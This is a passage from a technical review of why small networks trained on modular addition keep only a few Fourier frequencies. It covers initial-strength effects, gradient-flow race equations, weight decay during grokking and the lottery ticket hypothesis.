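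A correlation between rates overstates how predictable a single run is. A frequency with a survival rate of 40%, for example, would be almost three times as likely to survive as the average frequency, but would still die in most runs. If the initial strengths in the embedding alone determined which frequencies survive, every survival rate would be either 0% or 100%. Ding and colleagues say they study rates because a large initial strength does not always lead to survival. The hidden-layer weights and the training sample must account for the rest of the influence. The experiment varied both at once, so it can't show which matters more.

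The researchers also tested a third property of the initial embedding, its circularity. This measures how much of the embedding's variation in the directions that belong to a frequency already follows a wave of that frequency. Circularity was higher in larger embeddings, but the evidence that it helps a frequency survive was inconclusive.

### Changing the initial strengths by hand

Initial strengths are random, so probably no other factor causes both a high strength and survival. Ding and colleagues also tested directly whether initial strength affects survival. They took the Fourier transform of a random embedding, increased or decreased the strength of one frequency, transformed the embedding back and trained the network from there. A frequency made much stronger than the others survived in nearly every run, and one made much weaker than average rarely survived.

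In a second experiment, they built embeddings with only two strong frequencies, chosen at random. The stronger one had signal s, the weaker one had signal rs, with r between 0 and 1, and all the others had signal 0.000001. The stronger one always survived, and the weaker one survived more often as r increased. This resembles the result in *Alternating Gradient Flows*, where a network with a fixed, uneven input encoding learned the strongest frequency first, although in this experiment the embedding could change during training.

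Training sometimes revived frequencies that had started with almost no strength, even though a second strong frequency was available. Ding and colleagues don't explain this, but the optimizer may be part of the reason. At its first step, AdamW moves every weight by about the learning rate, here 0.01, however small the gradient is. If the directions of these moves were random, a single step would give every frequency about one-hundredth of its usual initial amplitude. A hundred steps in a consistent direction could move a weight by 1, the size of a typical initial weight. A frequency that starts at zero is at a disadvantage, but AdamW can build it up quickly if doing so reduces the loss.

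### Early growth and the 83.8% classifier

The second predictor is the change in a frequency's squared strength early in training, which Ding and colleagues measured at each of steps 1 to 4. This change combines the effects of the loss gradient, which can strengthen a frequency, and weight decay, which shrinks it. Weight decay dominates at this stage, so the frequencies shrink, but those that shrink less are more likely to survive. Frequencies that start strong and shrink little are the most likely to survive.

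A frequency's initial strength and its early growth are not independent predictors. Weight decay removes a fixed percentage, so a strong frequency loses more in absolute terms than a weak one. If a strong frequency still shrinks less than the others, the loss gradient must be offsetting more of the decay. The gradient also depends on the hidden layers and the training sample, so early growth provides information that isn't in the initial embedding.

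The researchers changed initial strengths by hand, but they did not change a frequency's early growth while keeping its strength the same, so the evidence for early growth is weaker in this respect. Early growth might predict survival without having much effect on it beyond that of strength.

Ding and colleagues trained a linear support vector machine to predict from a frequency's initial strength and early growth whether it would survive. This classifier, which here separates surviving frequencies from the rest with a straight line, was 83.8% accurate.

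This sounds high, but most frequencies die, so a rule that ignores the weights and always predicts death also does well:

| Survivors out of 29 | Accuracy of always predicting "dies" |
|---|---|
| 3 | 89.7% |
| 4 | 86.2% |
| 5 | 82.8% |

With five survivors, the classifier beats the rule of always predicting death by one percentage point, but with three or four it does worse. Its accuracy would mean more if the researchers had balanced the classes, using equal numbers of surviving and dead frequencies, because always predicting death would then score 50%. The paper does not say whether they balanced the classes or tested the classifier on runs not used to train it.

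Even on the favourable reading, the classifier would be poor at identifying the survivors of a single run. Suppose it correctly classifies 83.8% of survivors and 83.8% of dead frequencies, and that four of the 29 frequencies survive. On average it would select 3.4 of the survivors and about four frequencies that die, so more than half of its selections would be wrong. A more useful test would count how many of the few highest-ranked frequencies in each new run survive.

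The survival rates and the experiments with altered strengths are therefore better evidence than the classifier. They show that the initial embedding affects which frequencies survive, but not that anyone can reliably predict the full list.

### Retraining with one or two frequencies

In another set of experiments, Ding and colleagues trained a network normally and noted which two frequencies were strongest at the end. They then returned to the initial embedding, removed all frequencies except one or both of these, and trained again. For comparison, they did the same with randomly chosen frequencies.

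| Frequencies kept at the start | Result of training |
|---|---|
| The strongest eventual winner | Other frequencies revive, and four circles survive |
| The two strongest eventual winners | These two are enough, and the loss falls to about 0.0000001 |
| One random frequency | Training struggles, and at least three circles survive |
| Two random frequencies | Training struggles, and at least three circles survive |

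With the two frequencies that eventually survived, the test loss fell sooner than in the original run. In the other three cases, it repeatedly spiked and fell. Other researchers have linked this pattern, known as the slingshot effect, to the Adam family of optimizers. None of the experiments produced a network that used a single circle.

The failure with one frequency is consistent with its small margin. At p = 59, a single cosine puts the correct answer only 0.0057 ahead of its closest rivals. The best possible pair, with equal weights, gives a margin of 0.34. That is 0.17 per frequency, about 30 times the margin of a single cosine. A network that starts with one circle can therefore increase its margin greatly by reviving another.

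It is less obvious why two random frequencies fail when two winners succeed. Perhaps some pairs work badly together. If one frequency is double the other, the margin at p = 59 is only 0.028, about one-twelfth of the best pair's margin. But only one pair in 14 is like this, and other pairs fall in between. Ding and colleagues do not say which frequencies they kept, so this explanation is untested.

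How Ding and colleagues chose the winners may also explain the result. The first run had already shown which frequencies suited the whole network, including its hidden layers and perhaps its training sample. They compare removing the other frequencies to doing part of the training in advance, and conclude that the initial embedding plays a significant role in which circles a network learns. The experiment supports the broader claim that the eventual winners are better starting points than random frequencies, but it can't separate the embedding's role from that of the other weights.

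The paper shows one loss curve for each case and does not report how often the results recurred. Repeating the experiment would be especially useful for two random frequencies, because the outcome could depend heavily on which two are chosen.

### Equations for the competition

Survival rates treat each frequency separately. To describe how frequencies affect one another, Ding and colleagues borrowed the Lotka–Volterra equations, which ecologists use to model interacting species. For x prey and y predators, they are

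dx/dt = αx − βxy and dy/dt = δxy − γy.

The products xy represent encounters, which reduce the number of prey and increase the number of predators. In the network version, each x is the squared strength of a frequency. Its rate of change can depend on the strengths of all the frequencies and on the products of any two of them.

For 29 frequencies, there are 29 single terms and 435 products, so each frequency's equation has 464 coefficients. The equations fitted the measured rates of change almost perfectly. But when the researchers used them to calculate whole trajectories, the errors accumulated and the calculation soon became unstable. They attribute this to overfitting, where the many coefficients had captured accidental details of the data.

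They then dropped the products and kept a linear system:

dxᵢ/dt = bᵢ + Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ xⱼ.

Each equation now has only 30 coefficients. If Aᵢⱼ is negative, frequency i grows more slowly, or shrinks faster, when frequency j is strong, which suggests competition. If it is positive, frequency j seems to help frequency i. Linear systems also have an exact solution,

x(t) = e^(At) x(0) + (e^(At) − I) A⁻¹ b,

which gives the strengths at any time t from those at the start.

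Ding and colleagues fitted this system to only the first 1,000 steps. The loss gradient that reaches the embedding peaks at about step 100 and has almost disappeared by step 1,000. After that, weight decay is the main influence on the strengths, so if later steps were included, the fit would mostly reflect decay.

Ordinary linear regression reproduced the trajectories almost perfectly. Lasso, a form of regression that penalizes the size of the coefficients and sets many of them to zero, fitted slightly less well but left only a few interactions. Some of the remaining pairs compete and others help each other.

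A good fit shows that a few simple equations can summarize how the strengths changed in a run, but not that the interactions in the equations are real. Many of the curves fall smoothly together because weight decay acts on all of them, so it is hard to tell from regression which frequency is affecting which. When several curves are nearly the same, Lasso may keep one and drop the others almost arbitrarily. Two frequencies can also seem to interact because both respond to something else, such as the falling loss.

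The fixed-embedding experiment also shows that the initial embedding is not enough to predict the survivors. Networks that start from the same embedding have the same initial strengths x(0). If A and b were also the same in every run, the equations would give the same survivors every time. The survivors vary, so A and b must depend on the hidden-layer weights and the training sample. The researchers can calculate A and b after observing the first 1,000 steps, but not from the initial embedding.

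The linear form is also only an approximation. In the standard Lotka–Volterra equations, a species with no members stays at zero. The linear system lacks this property, so a strong competitor can push a frequency's squared strength below zero, which is impossible. Ding and colleagues say the linear equations are not surprising, because theory predicts nearly linear training in very wide networks. But that theory assumes the weights hardly change, whereas here most of the frequencies in the embedding disappear.

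One direct test of the interactions is to raise frequency j at the start and see whether frequency i then grows more slowly, as a negative Aᵢⱼ predicts. The experiments that altered one frequency measured only whether that frequency survived. A second test uses symmetry. For a prime modulus and random training samples, the average effect of l on k must equal the average effect of ml on mk for any relabelling m. At p = 59, the 812 possible effects of one frequency on another therefore reduce to 28 average values. If real interactions cause the coefficients, the coefficients should show this pattern over many runs.

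The comparison with ecology also does not by itself explain why initial strengths matter so much in the networks of Ding and colleagues. Abramson's *Statistics of extinction and survival in Lotka-Volterra systems* studied systems of many competing species with random interactions. The number of survivors depended strongly on the statistics of the interactions, but a species' chance of survival was only weakly related to the initial conditions. A head start must therefore help a frequency in some way that the analogy leaves out.

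### Evidence from other networks

Ding and colleagues tested one architecture with large initial weights. If every weight starts with a standard deviation of 1, as the paper states, and the hidden neurons are ReLUs, the initial logits have a standard deviation of about 800. Common initialization methods scale the weights down in wide layers to avoid such large values. The correlation of 0.85 could differ in a network with smaller initial weights or in a transformer.

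In the closest later test, *Grokking as a Subspace Search*, Jeong, Kim and Hwang (2026) trained networks on S5, the group of rearrangements of five objects, instead of modular addition. The group's representations play the role of frequencies. The two smallest that can solve the task both use 4 × 4 matrices, and each occupies 16 of the 120 dimensions of the input space. They measured alignment, the share of the embedding's squared size that lies in a representation's dimensions. This corresponds to a frequency's share of the squared Fourier strength.

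With random initial weights and one fixed training sample, the same representation won in all 20 runs, whichever of the two started with the larger alignment. Initial alignment therefore did not predict the winner in this comparison. But when Jeong and colleagues raised the losing representation's initial alignment far enough above its usual value of about 0.133, it won.

| Initial alignment of the usual loser | Lead over the normal value | Runs it won |
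|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 13% | 3 of 10 |
| 0.165 | 24% | 4 of 5 |
| 0.18 | 35% | 5 of 5 |

These results may differ from those at p = 59 because random initial weights provide too small a lead in S5. The S5 networks have two embeddings with 256 entries per element, and each representation covers 16 dimensions, so random fluctuations largely average out. The initial alignment typically varies by only about 1.5% of its value, far less than the leads that changed the winner. In the networks of Ding and colleagues, the corresponding variation is about 9%, and the strongest frequency starts about 19% above the average.

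No relabelling of S5 turns one of the two representations into the other, so training can favour one on average, which it cannot do with frequencies at a prime modulus. Chughtai and colleagues had also found one of these representations more often than the other. Jeong and colleagues say they do not know why the same one survives every time.

Their networks also show that the strongest representation early in training may not be the strongest at the end. At step 10,000, the sign representation, which records only whether a permutation is even or odd, made up 96% of the part of the logits that representations explain, although on its own it cannot raise accuracy over all pairs above 1 in 60. The representation that finally dominated overtook it only towards the end of the delay before generalization, which had a median of about 64,000 steps. Modular addition with a prime modulus has no equivalent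 of the sign representation, since every frequency can solve the task alone, so early growth may be a better predictor there.

Initial strength affected the timing of generalization much more predictably. Jeong and colleagues rotated the initial embeddings towards the usual winner, without changing their size, and trained from 13 different levels of alignment. Networks with higher alignment generalized sooner. In their fitted formula, doubling the alignment from its normal value cuts the time to about one-ninth. Rotating the embeddings towards random directions made no clear difference.

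They also paused 20 ordinary runs at step 5,000 and rotated the embeddings. Compared with the original runs, generalization came 2.4 times sooner after a rotation towards the usual winner, but only 1.1 times sooner after an equally large rotation in a random direction. This supports the idea that strengthening a representation makes it grow faster.

In some training setups, the data can completely override the initial weights. The six networks in *The Order Is The Message*, trained with a modulus of 9,973, all had 101 as their strongest frequency, of the 4,986 available. The training pairs came in a fixed order, sorted first by the remainder of a after division by 99. Since 9,973/99 is about 100.7, frequency 101 nearly matches the spacing of 99 in that order. The frequency was identifiable within three epochs.

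According to the paper, each update changes the weights at which the network computes the next gradient. These effects tend to cancel when the data is reshuffled every epoch, but they can build up in the same direction when the order is fixed. The conditions were unusual, because the networks saw only 0.3% of the pairs, in batches of 256, and did not generalize from the same data with ordinary shuffling. At p = 97, with 26.5% of the pairs, networks also generalized with ordinary shuffling, and a fixed order was only about 20% faster in a single-seed comparison. A prediction from initial strength can therefore fail if the order of the data has a strong enough pattern.

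In one-hot networks with a single hidden layer, the only thing left to predict is which frequency each neuron learns. He et al. found that this depends on both initial strength and phase misalignment. The experiments on whole embeddings did not measure phases.

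## How does one frequency take over a neuron?

According to He and colleagues, the frequencies in a neuron's initial weights grow at different rates until one dominates. While all the weights are small, these frequencies grow without affecting one another. The stronger a frequency becomes, the faster it grows, so a small initial lead can become very large.

Their equations describe a one-hot network with one hidden layer of squaring neurons, trained on the complete addition table with cross-entropy loss. The two inputs share weights. The analysis replaces training steps with gradient flow, the limit of very small steps, in which the weights change continuously.

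### Why the frequencies grow separately

At the start of training, all the logits are close to zero, so the softmax gives each of the p answers a probability of about 1/p. He et al. show that lowering the loss is then nearly the same as raising the correct answer's lead over the average answer, summed over all input pairs. Apart from a constant factor, this sum is the average lead that Morwani et al. used to find the best single neuron. Each neuron contributes to the sum separately, so one neuron's growth doesn't depend on the others as long as the logits stay small.

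The frequencies within a neuron separate for a different reason. Write the neuron's input weights as a sum of waves αₖ cos(2πkx/p + φₖ) and its output weights as a sum of waves βₖ cos(2πkc/p + ψₖ). The heights αₖ and βₖ are the input and output strengths of frequency k. Only the product of the two inputs affects the average lead, so the calculation involves products of three waves, such as

cos(2πka/p) · cos(2πlb/p) · cos(2πn(a + b)/p).

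Added up over all pairs a and b, this product is zero unless k, l and n are the same frequency. Shifting the phases of the waves doesn't change that. The neuron's total contribution to the lead is therefore

(p²/2) · Σ αₖ² βₖ cos Dₖ,

where Dₖ = 2φₖ − ψₖ is the phase misalignment. No term mixes two frequencies, so each one grows as if the others were absent.

### The equations for one frequency

He and colleagues derive the growth equations from the gradient of each individual weight. The formula for the total lead gives the same equations more quickly, because gradient flow moves the weights in the direction that raises the lead fastest. For a single frequency, with the subscript k left out:

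1. The slope of α²β cos D is 2αβ cos D in the direction of α and α² cos D in the direction of β.
2. A wave of height α spreads over p weights whose squares add up to pα²/2. Dividing the factor p²/2 by p/2 leaves p, so α grows at the rate 2pαβ cos D and β at the rate pα² cos D.
3. The same calculation for the phases makes φ turn at the rate −2pβ sin D and ψ at the rate p(α²/β) sin D. The two phases turn in opposite directions.
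4. Since D = 2φ − ψ, its rate of change is twice the rate of φ minus the rate of ψ.

With a prime for the rate of change over time, the result is

α′ = 2pαβ cos D

β′ = pα² cos D

D′ = −p(4β + α²/β) sin D.

Both strengths grow when D is less than a quarter turn, because cos D is then positive, and shrink when D is between a quarter and half a turn. Under the third equation, D moves towards zero from either side, and moves faster when the strengths are larger. Alignment and growth therefore reinforce each other. D fails to move towards zero only if it starts at exactly half a turn, where sin D is zero, and random weights have zero probability of starting there.

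### Two quantities that stay constant

During this stage, α² − 2β² and α²β sin D both keep their initial values. For α² − 2β², the rate of change is

2αα′ − 4ββ′ = 4pα²β cos D − 4pα²β cos D = 0.

α²β sin D stays constant because α²β grows at the rate pα²(4β² + α²) cos D, and the shrinking of sin D exactly cancels the effect of that growth.

This second calculation also shows that the main text of He and colleagues has a misprint in the equation for D′, where the bracket is given as 4β − α²/β. With a minus sign, α²β sin D would not stay constant. The paper's own equations for the two phases also give a plus sign, as does its appendix.

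The first constant means α is close to √2 · β once both layers' strengths are much larger than at the start, because the initial difference then hardly matters. The second constant means sin D has to fall as α²β rises, so alignment improves as the strengths grow.

Suppose both strengths start at the same value κ, and D starts at 90°. By the time β reaches 1.8κ, the misalignment is only about 6°. The phases therefore line up while the weights are still close to their initial size, so equations for small weights can describe the whole alignment process.

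### From a 20% lead to a fourfold lead

The race is easiest to calculate for frequencies that start perfectly aligned, with α = √2 · β. The misalignment then stays at zero, the ratio of the strengths stays at √2, and the equations reduce to β′ = 2pβ². If β starts at β₀, the solution is

β(t) = β₀ / (1 − 2pβ₀t).

Here t is the number of training steps times the step size. The table follows two frequencies at p = 23, one of which starts 20% stronger.

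| Time t | Start at 0.010 | Start at 0.012 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010 | 0.012 | 1.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.013 | 0.017 | 1.28 |
| 1.0 | 0.019 | 0.027 | 1.45 |
| 1.5 | 0.032 | 0.070 | 2.16 |
| 1.7 | 0.046 | 0.195 | 4.25 |

The growth rate is proportional to the square of the strength, so the stronger frequency's 20% lead widens, slowly at first and then abruptly. Under ordinary exponential growth, the lead would stay at 20%. In the formula, the stronger frequency reaches infinity at t = 1.81 and the weaker one at t = 2.17. Real weights never get that far, because the equations stop applying once the logits are no longer small.

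The weaker frequency also grows during the competition, more than fourfold by t = 1.7, and no term in the equations suppresses it. It loses because the gradient fades once the network starts to answer correctly, and by then the stronger frequency is much larger.

The same arithmetic applies to two neurons with different starting strengths or phases, which explains why training with squaring neurons tends to be unstable.

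### What the proofs cover

He et al. prove that the fastest-growing frequency takes over, but their proof covers only the special case where every frequency starts with the same strength κ in both layers and the phases alone are random. In that case, the frequency with the smallest misalignment, in either direction, becomes dominant with high probability. This takes time at most of the order of log p/(pκ), an upper bound that doubles if the initial weights are halved.

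The proof compares frequencies in pairs. If two frequencies start equally strong, the better aligned one grows faster at first. It is then both stronger and better aligned, and each advantage helps preserve the other, so it stays ahead in both. The rest of the proof shows that the gap between the two best-aligned frequencies is usually large enough for the best-aligned one to become much stronger than the others within the stated time.

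This result leaves out the small errors that come from treating every answer as equally likely. So does their theorem that D falls to zero from any start except half a turn. That theorem also shows that in a very wide network the final input phases are spread evenly around the circle, as full diversification requires.

A third result does account for the errors, but for a simpler starting point in which each neuron has only one frequency. The other frequencies then stay negligible while the weights remain within a constant factor of their initial size. This confirms that the frequencies hardly mix early on, although there is no race between them in this case.

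### Strength against alignment

The corollary therefore covers the case where phases decide which frequency wins. The evidence that initial strength also matters comes from the equations and from simulations. In one simulation, He and colleagues varied a frequency's initial strength and misalignment and measured its output strength after 10,000 steps. Frequencies that started strong and well aligned ended up largest. Those that started close to half a turn out of alignment barely grew, whatever their initial strength.

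In a random neuron, the strongest frequency is often not the best aligned one. The equations show how these two advantages compare. A frequency that starts twice as strong in both layers follows the same path twice as fast, so the time it needs is inversely proportional to its initial strength. When a frequency is equally strong in both layers, the constants reduce the three equations to one, which gives the time until the strength would become infinite. The table shows this time relative to the time for a perfectly aligned frequency.

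| Initial misalignment | 0° | 30° | 60° | 90° | 120° | 150° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative time | 1.00 | 1.02 | 1.08 | 1.21 | 1.44 | 1.97 |

A frequency that starts at 90° therefore needs to be only 21% stronger to match a perfectly aligned one. Beyond 90°, the extra strength needed rises quickly, because the strengths shrink until D reaches 90° and then take just as long to recover. For a frequency that starts at 150°, the input strength falls by about a quarter before it starts to rise.

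At p = 23, each neuron has 11 frequencies. If their misalignments are random, the smallest is 15° on average and the next smallest 30°. Frequencies at those two angles differ by only about 1.5% in the time they take to grow, so the second takes over if it starts 2% stronger. With normally distributed random weights, the strengths in each layer typically differ from their average by about half of that average. Initial strength should therefore often determine which of the well-aligned frequencies takes over.

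In a web article about the paper, He and colleagues write that phase alignment and strength both affect which frequency wins. This fits the equations better than their statement elsewhere in the article that phase alignment, rather than strength, determines the winner. That statement is true when all the strengths are equal, as in their proof, but not for ordinary random weights.

### Experiments at modulus 23

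To test the theory, He and colleagues tracked all 11 frequencies inside one neuron of a network with 512 squaring neurons and small random weights. They report that frequency 7, which came to dominate, started with the smallest misalignment and pulled away after about 1,000 steps, while the others grew only slowly. Its initial strength was also fairly high, so we can't tell from this example how much each advantage contributed.

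In another experiment, each neuron started with a single frequency, at a strength of 0.02 in both layers. The strengths barely changed until the phases aligned, at around step 4,000, and then rose quickly. With squaring neurons, the other frequencies stayed at zero throughout the plotted period.

The main experiments used ReLU neurons, which the equations don't describe, but the phases of the two layers still lined up almost exactly. Squaring and the absolute value can replace the ReLU in the trained network, and He and colleagues found that x⁴, x⁸ and the exponential function can also replace it. Replacing the ReLU with x reduced accuracy to 4.1%, and replacing it with x³ reduced accuracy to 3.6%, both no better than guessing.

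The functions that failed are odd, meaning that changing the sign of the input only changes the sign of the output. ReLU is the sum of an odd part, x/2, and an even part, |x|/2. When the phases are evenly spread, the odd part's contributions cancel across neurons, so the network computes its answer with the even part. Squaring is a simple even function.

Wang and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by training networks with each function from the start. Linear neurons barely fit even the training pairs, and neurons that used tanh, a smooth odd function, generalized poorly. Squaring and ReLU neurons generalized well with suitable weight decay.

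### What changes with ReLU neurons

Replacing ReLU with squaring after training shows that squaring can stand in for ReLU in the finished network, but not that networks train the same way with either function. A ReLU neuron switches on or off according to the sum of all its waves, so its frequencies are not independent even when the weights are tiny.

The speed of growth also differs. In the gradient He and colleagues calculate for an aligned ReLU neuron with one frequency, α and β each grow at a rate proportional to the other, so both grow exponentially. If one such neuron starts 20% stronger than another in both layers, its lead stays at 20%, which may help explain why the trained ReLU neurons have waves of nearly equal size.

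It also means that the runaway growth in the earlier example can't be why one frequency takes over a ReLU neuron. The proof for ReLU neurons starts from weights that already have a single frequency, and shows that training mostly preserves it. The experiments show how a ReLU neuron gets from many frequencies to one, but the theory doesn't explain it.

When He et al. started ReLU neurons with a single frequency, k, training added small amounts of other frequencies. The input weights gained the odd multiples 3k and 5k, and the output weights gained 2k and 3k. Higher multiples were weaker. For example, a neuron that started with frequency 1 had small input components at frequencies 3 and 5 after 30,000 steps.

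The cause is that a ReLU adds multiples of k to a wave of frequency k, like the overtones of a distorted musical note, and the gradient carries these multiples back into the weights. For the rth multiple, He and colleagues prove that the push falls off roughly as 1/r² in the limit of large p. (The formal statement says that only odd multiples reach the output weights. The calculation in the proof assigns this restriction to the input weights, which agrees with the experiment.)

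The exact formulas in the proof give the size of the first update from a pure, aligned wave, relative to the update at frequency k itself:

| Multiple of k | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input weights | 0 | 60% | 0 | 14% |
| Output weights | 20% | 9% | 5% | 3% |

The push towards 3k in the input weights is much larger than the one-ninth that He and colleagues quote in their web article, which treats the 1/r² rule as exact. But these figures describe only a single update, and the leakage in the trained weights remained small.

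Leakage into 2k could also explain some of the doubled frequencies that Chughtai and colleagues found in the logits of their perceptrons. Even if the input weights contain only k, an output wave at 2k can combine with the ReLU's overtone at 2k to produce a component at that frequency in the logits.

### Weight decay and the three stages of grokking

In the runs on the complete table, which used no weight decay, the losing frequencies are simply left behind. Removing them becomes important when the network has to generalize from incomplete data. He and colleagues trained a ReLU network at p = 23 on 75% of the pairs with a weight decay of 2.0, and divided the run into three stages:

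| Stage | Steps | Test accuracy at the end | Size of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0 to about 2,200 | about 70% | grows quickly |
| Fast generalization | about 2,200 to 10,000 | about 95% | still grows |
| Slow cleanup | after about 10,000 | approaches 100% | shrinks slightly |

The network reaches 70% test accuracy by the end of memorization without having learned addition. Because the two inputs share their weights, the network gives the same output for (a, b) and (b, a), so if it has memorized one, it also gets the other right. With 75% of the pairs in the training set, this alone should produce a test accuracy of about 72%. The network failed on every test pair whose reverse was not in the training set.

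Symmetry also affected the order of memorization. By step 1,000, the network had learned the training pairs that appeared in both orders. Its accuracy on pairs that appeared in only one order had dropped to zero, below its level before training, and it learned those pairs last.

A rough version of the race takes place during memorization. The frequencies separate exactly only if the sums run over the complete table. With a quarter of the pairs missing, the mixed products do not fully cancel, so the frequencies interfere with one another. At step 2,200, most neurons had a dominant frequency but still contained noticeable amounts of others. With this mixture, the network fitted the training pairs but failed on the rest.

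Weight decay then shrank the losing frequencies in the mixture. It shrinks every component of a neuron by the same percentage, but the loss gradient keeps rebuilding the dominant frequency and does little to rebuild the others. If the step size was 0.0001, as in the other ReLU runs, a component that the gradient did not rebuild would shrink by 0.02% per step. Over the 7,800 steps of the second stage, it would fall to about a fifth of its size.

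To track the cleanup, He and colleagues measured how concentrated each neuron's weights were on a few Fourier components. This concentration rose throughout training, and test accuracy rose with it. After about step 10,000, the training loss was so low that weight decay was nearly the only thing still changing the weights, and the remaining errors disappeared slowly.

The run supports this account of the cleanup, but it only shows several quantities changing together. A direct test would be to delete the losing frequencies by hand at step 2,200 and check whether test accuracy rises immediately.

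### Deriving the race from the training data

He et al. split the weights into Fourier waves and then show that the waves grow separately. Wang et al. instead derive the waves from the training data. Their main tool is the probability signature, a table of conditional probabilities calculated from the training examples before training begins.

In modular addition, knowing a alone doesn't help predict the answer, because every answer is equally likely. The simplest signatures are therefore flat and contribute nothing to the early gradient. The first informative signature gives the joint probability of b and the answer for a fixed a. For the complete addition table, this signature is a shift matrix, whose eigenvectors are the Fourier waves.

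The two inputs have separate weights in this network, so each frequency has three complex components, û and v̂ for the inputs and ŵ for the output. Their sizes are strengths and their angles are phases. With weight decay λ, a constant C and a bar for the complex conjugate, which reverses the phase, the early equations are

û′ = C ŵ v̂̅ − λû, v̂′ = C ŵ û̅ − λv̂, ŵ′ = C û v̂ − λŵ.

These equations have the same structure as those of He and colleagues: each component grows in proportion to the product of the other two. Different frequencies again do not mix, and the phases align as the strengths grow. Wang and colleagues prove that the frequency that would reach infinity first becomes dominant, whatever combination of strength and phase makes it first.

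They also include weight decay in the race, which the equations for α, β and D leave out. Shrinking all the weights at a steady rate affects relative growth in the same way as running the equations without decay on a clock that slows down and never passes a fixed time. In the earlier example's time units, that limit is 1/λ. A frequency can take off only if it would reach infinity before that limit without decay.

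The two frequencies in the example would reach infinity at t = 1.81 and t = 2.17. With λ = 0.5, the clock stops at t = 2, so the frequency that starts at 0.012 grows and the one that starts at 0.010 dies out. The equation β′ = 2pβ² − λβ gives the same answer, because its growth term exceeds its decay term only when β is above λ/(2p), which is 0.0109 here. With weight decay, a small difference in initial strength can therefore determine whether a frequency survives. If no frequency in a neuron starts above this threshold, the whole neuron dies out.

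This matches what Wang and colleagues saw in their networks of 2,000 neurons, trained at p = 113 with partly random labels. Most neurons shrank towards zero, and the few that grew each had a clear dominant frequency. Among the 100 neurons most strongly dominated by a single frequency, nearly all the growth came from the correctly labelled pairs.

These networks also trained on an incomplete table. The researchers prove that sampling the table at random adds errors that average zero and shrink as p grows, and that random labels weaken the main term in proportion to the fraction of labels that are random. So treating the frequencies as growing separately is a reasonable approximation for incomplete data too, at least early in training. In their measurements, the approximate gradient pointed in nearly the same direction as the true one, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.9.

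Wang and colleagues tested these predictions on a much smaller network, with 50 neurons, p = 7 and the smooth activation function GELU. They ran the simplified equations and the real training from the same initial weights. About half the neurons developed a dominant frequency, and in 93% of those it was the one the equations predicted. Guessing among the three available frequencies would be right only a third of the time. But the result rests on about 25 neurons, and predicting one of three frequencies is much easier than predicting one of the 56 at p = 113.

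Because the method starts from the data, it also works for other tasks. For XOR, which compares two numbers bit by bit, on the numbers 0 to 63, the signatures lead to a different set of patterns, the Hadamard basis, whose only values are +1 and −1 up to scaling. As the method predicted, trained networks developed neurons each dominated by a single pattern from this set.

### Averages over all the neurons

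Two earlier accounts describe the whole network instead of single neurons. Tian (2024), in *Composing Global Optimizers to Reasoning Tasks via Algebraic Objects in Neural Nets*, considers the mean-field limit, in which the number of neurons goes to infinity and only sums over all of them matter. Wang and Wang (2025), in *Why Neural Network Can Discover Symbolic Structures with Gradient-based Training*, make this approach rigorous by treating the neurons as a continuous distribution that changes during training. Wang and Wang are not the researchers behind the probability signatures.

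He and colleagues compare their own equations with Tian's. For any three frequencies k, l and n, Tian multiplies a neuron's input components at k and l by its output component at n, and adds up the products over all neurons. Call this sum R. A heuristic calculation then gives

R′ = 2ζ · (target − R),

where ζ stays of roughly constant size during training. The target is 1 if k, l and n are the same frequency and 0 otherwise.

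When all three frequencies are the same, R is proportional to the sum of α²β cos D over the neurons, plus an imaginary part that contains sin D. So α²β cos D should build up across the network, and the contributions of sin D should cancel or disappear. Aligned phases achieve both. When the frequencies differ, R has to vanish. It does if each neuron has only one frequency, but it could also vanish because positive and negative contributions from different neurons cancel. The sums therefore do not show that each neuron settles on one frequency, or which one.

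Tian's equation includes a stopping point, which the equations for small weights lack. Each frequency grows until its sum reaches the target and then levels off. The stopping point comes from a modified squared-error loss, which is lowest when the outputs have a particular size. With cross-entropy, the logits can keep growing, and the gradient fades only gradually.

Each frequency has its own target, so the growth of one does not limit the growth of another. In the single-neuron equations, each neuron's frequency is also determined independently of other neurons. Under both accounts, the network therefore uses every frequency, and neither explains why networks with a trainable embedding keep only a few.

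## Are the winning frequencies lottery tickets?

A small initial advantage can decide which frequency takes over a neuron or survives in an embedding, and researchers often call such winners lottery tickets. The original lottery ticket hypothesis is about sets of individual weights, so evidence for one kind of ticket does not necessarily support the other.

### The original hypothesis

Trained networks often keep working after researchers prune them, which means deleting most of their weights. But a pruned network usually learns poorly if it has to start again from random weights. Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, found a way around this:

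1. Give a network random initial weights and save a copy of them.
2. Train the network.
3. Delete the smallest weights. The list of weights to keep is called a mask.
4. Rewind the remaining weights to their saved initial values.
5. Train this smaller network, holding the deleted weights at zero.

Repeating steps 2 to 4 several times, with a few more deletions in each round, finds smaller networks that still train well.

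The lottery ticket hypothesis is that a large, randomly initialized network contains a much smaller subnetwork that, trained alone, reaches at least the full network's test accuracy in no more training steps. Frankle and Carbin call this subnetwork a winning ticket. *A Survey of Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) says tickets can even outperform the full network, and criticizes the field for having no agreed experimental setup.

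In one test, Frankle and Carbin trained a network of 266,000 weights to recognize handwritten digits. A ticket with 21% of the weights left reached its lowest loss on held-out data 38% sooner than the full network. They then trained networks with the same connections as the ticket but new random initial weights. The ticket with its original weights learned 2.5 times as fast as these networks and was half a percentage point more accurate, so the particular initial values mattered as well as the choice of connections.

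The procedure finds a ticket only after the full network has been trained. Frankle and Carbin also conjecture that ordinary training finds and trains a well-initialized subset of the weights, but they call this untested. People who call a winning frequency a ticket usually mean something closer to the conjecture than to the hypothesis.

A frequency is also not a subnetwork in this sense. Every number in a random embedding mixes all the frequencies, so no mask over individual weights can keep one frequency and delete another without first applying a Fourier transform. Ding and colleagues retrained with only the two eventual winners kept at their initial strengths, which is roughly the ticket procedure applied to frequencies. One difference is that their training could rebuild the deleted frequencies.

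### Two accounts of how a circuit starts

*A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking* (Nanda and Lieberum, 2022), an online post that preceded the paper by Nanda and colleagues, discusses why training builds circuits. A circuit is a group of parts that carry out a computation together. One example in the post is the induction circuit, which lets a language model continue a repeated passage. One attention head records which word came before each word, and a second head uses these records to find what followed an earlier copy of the current word. Neither head is useful without the other, so at first there seems to be no gradient to build either.

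Modular addition has the same problem. A circle in the embedding is useful only if the later layers multiply its waves and read off the answer at the same frequency.

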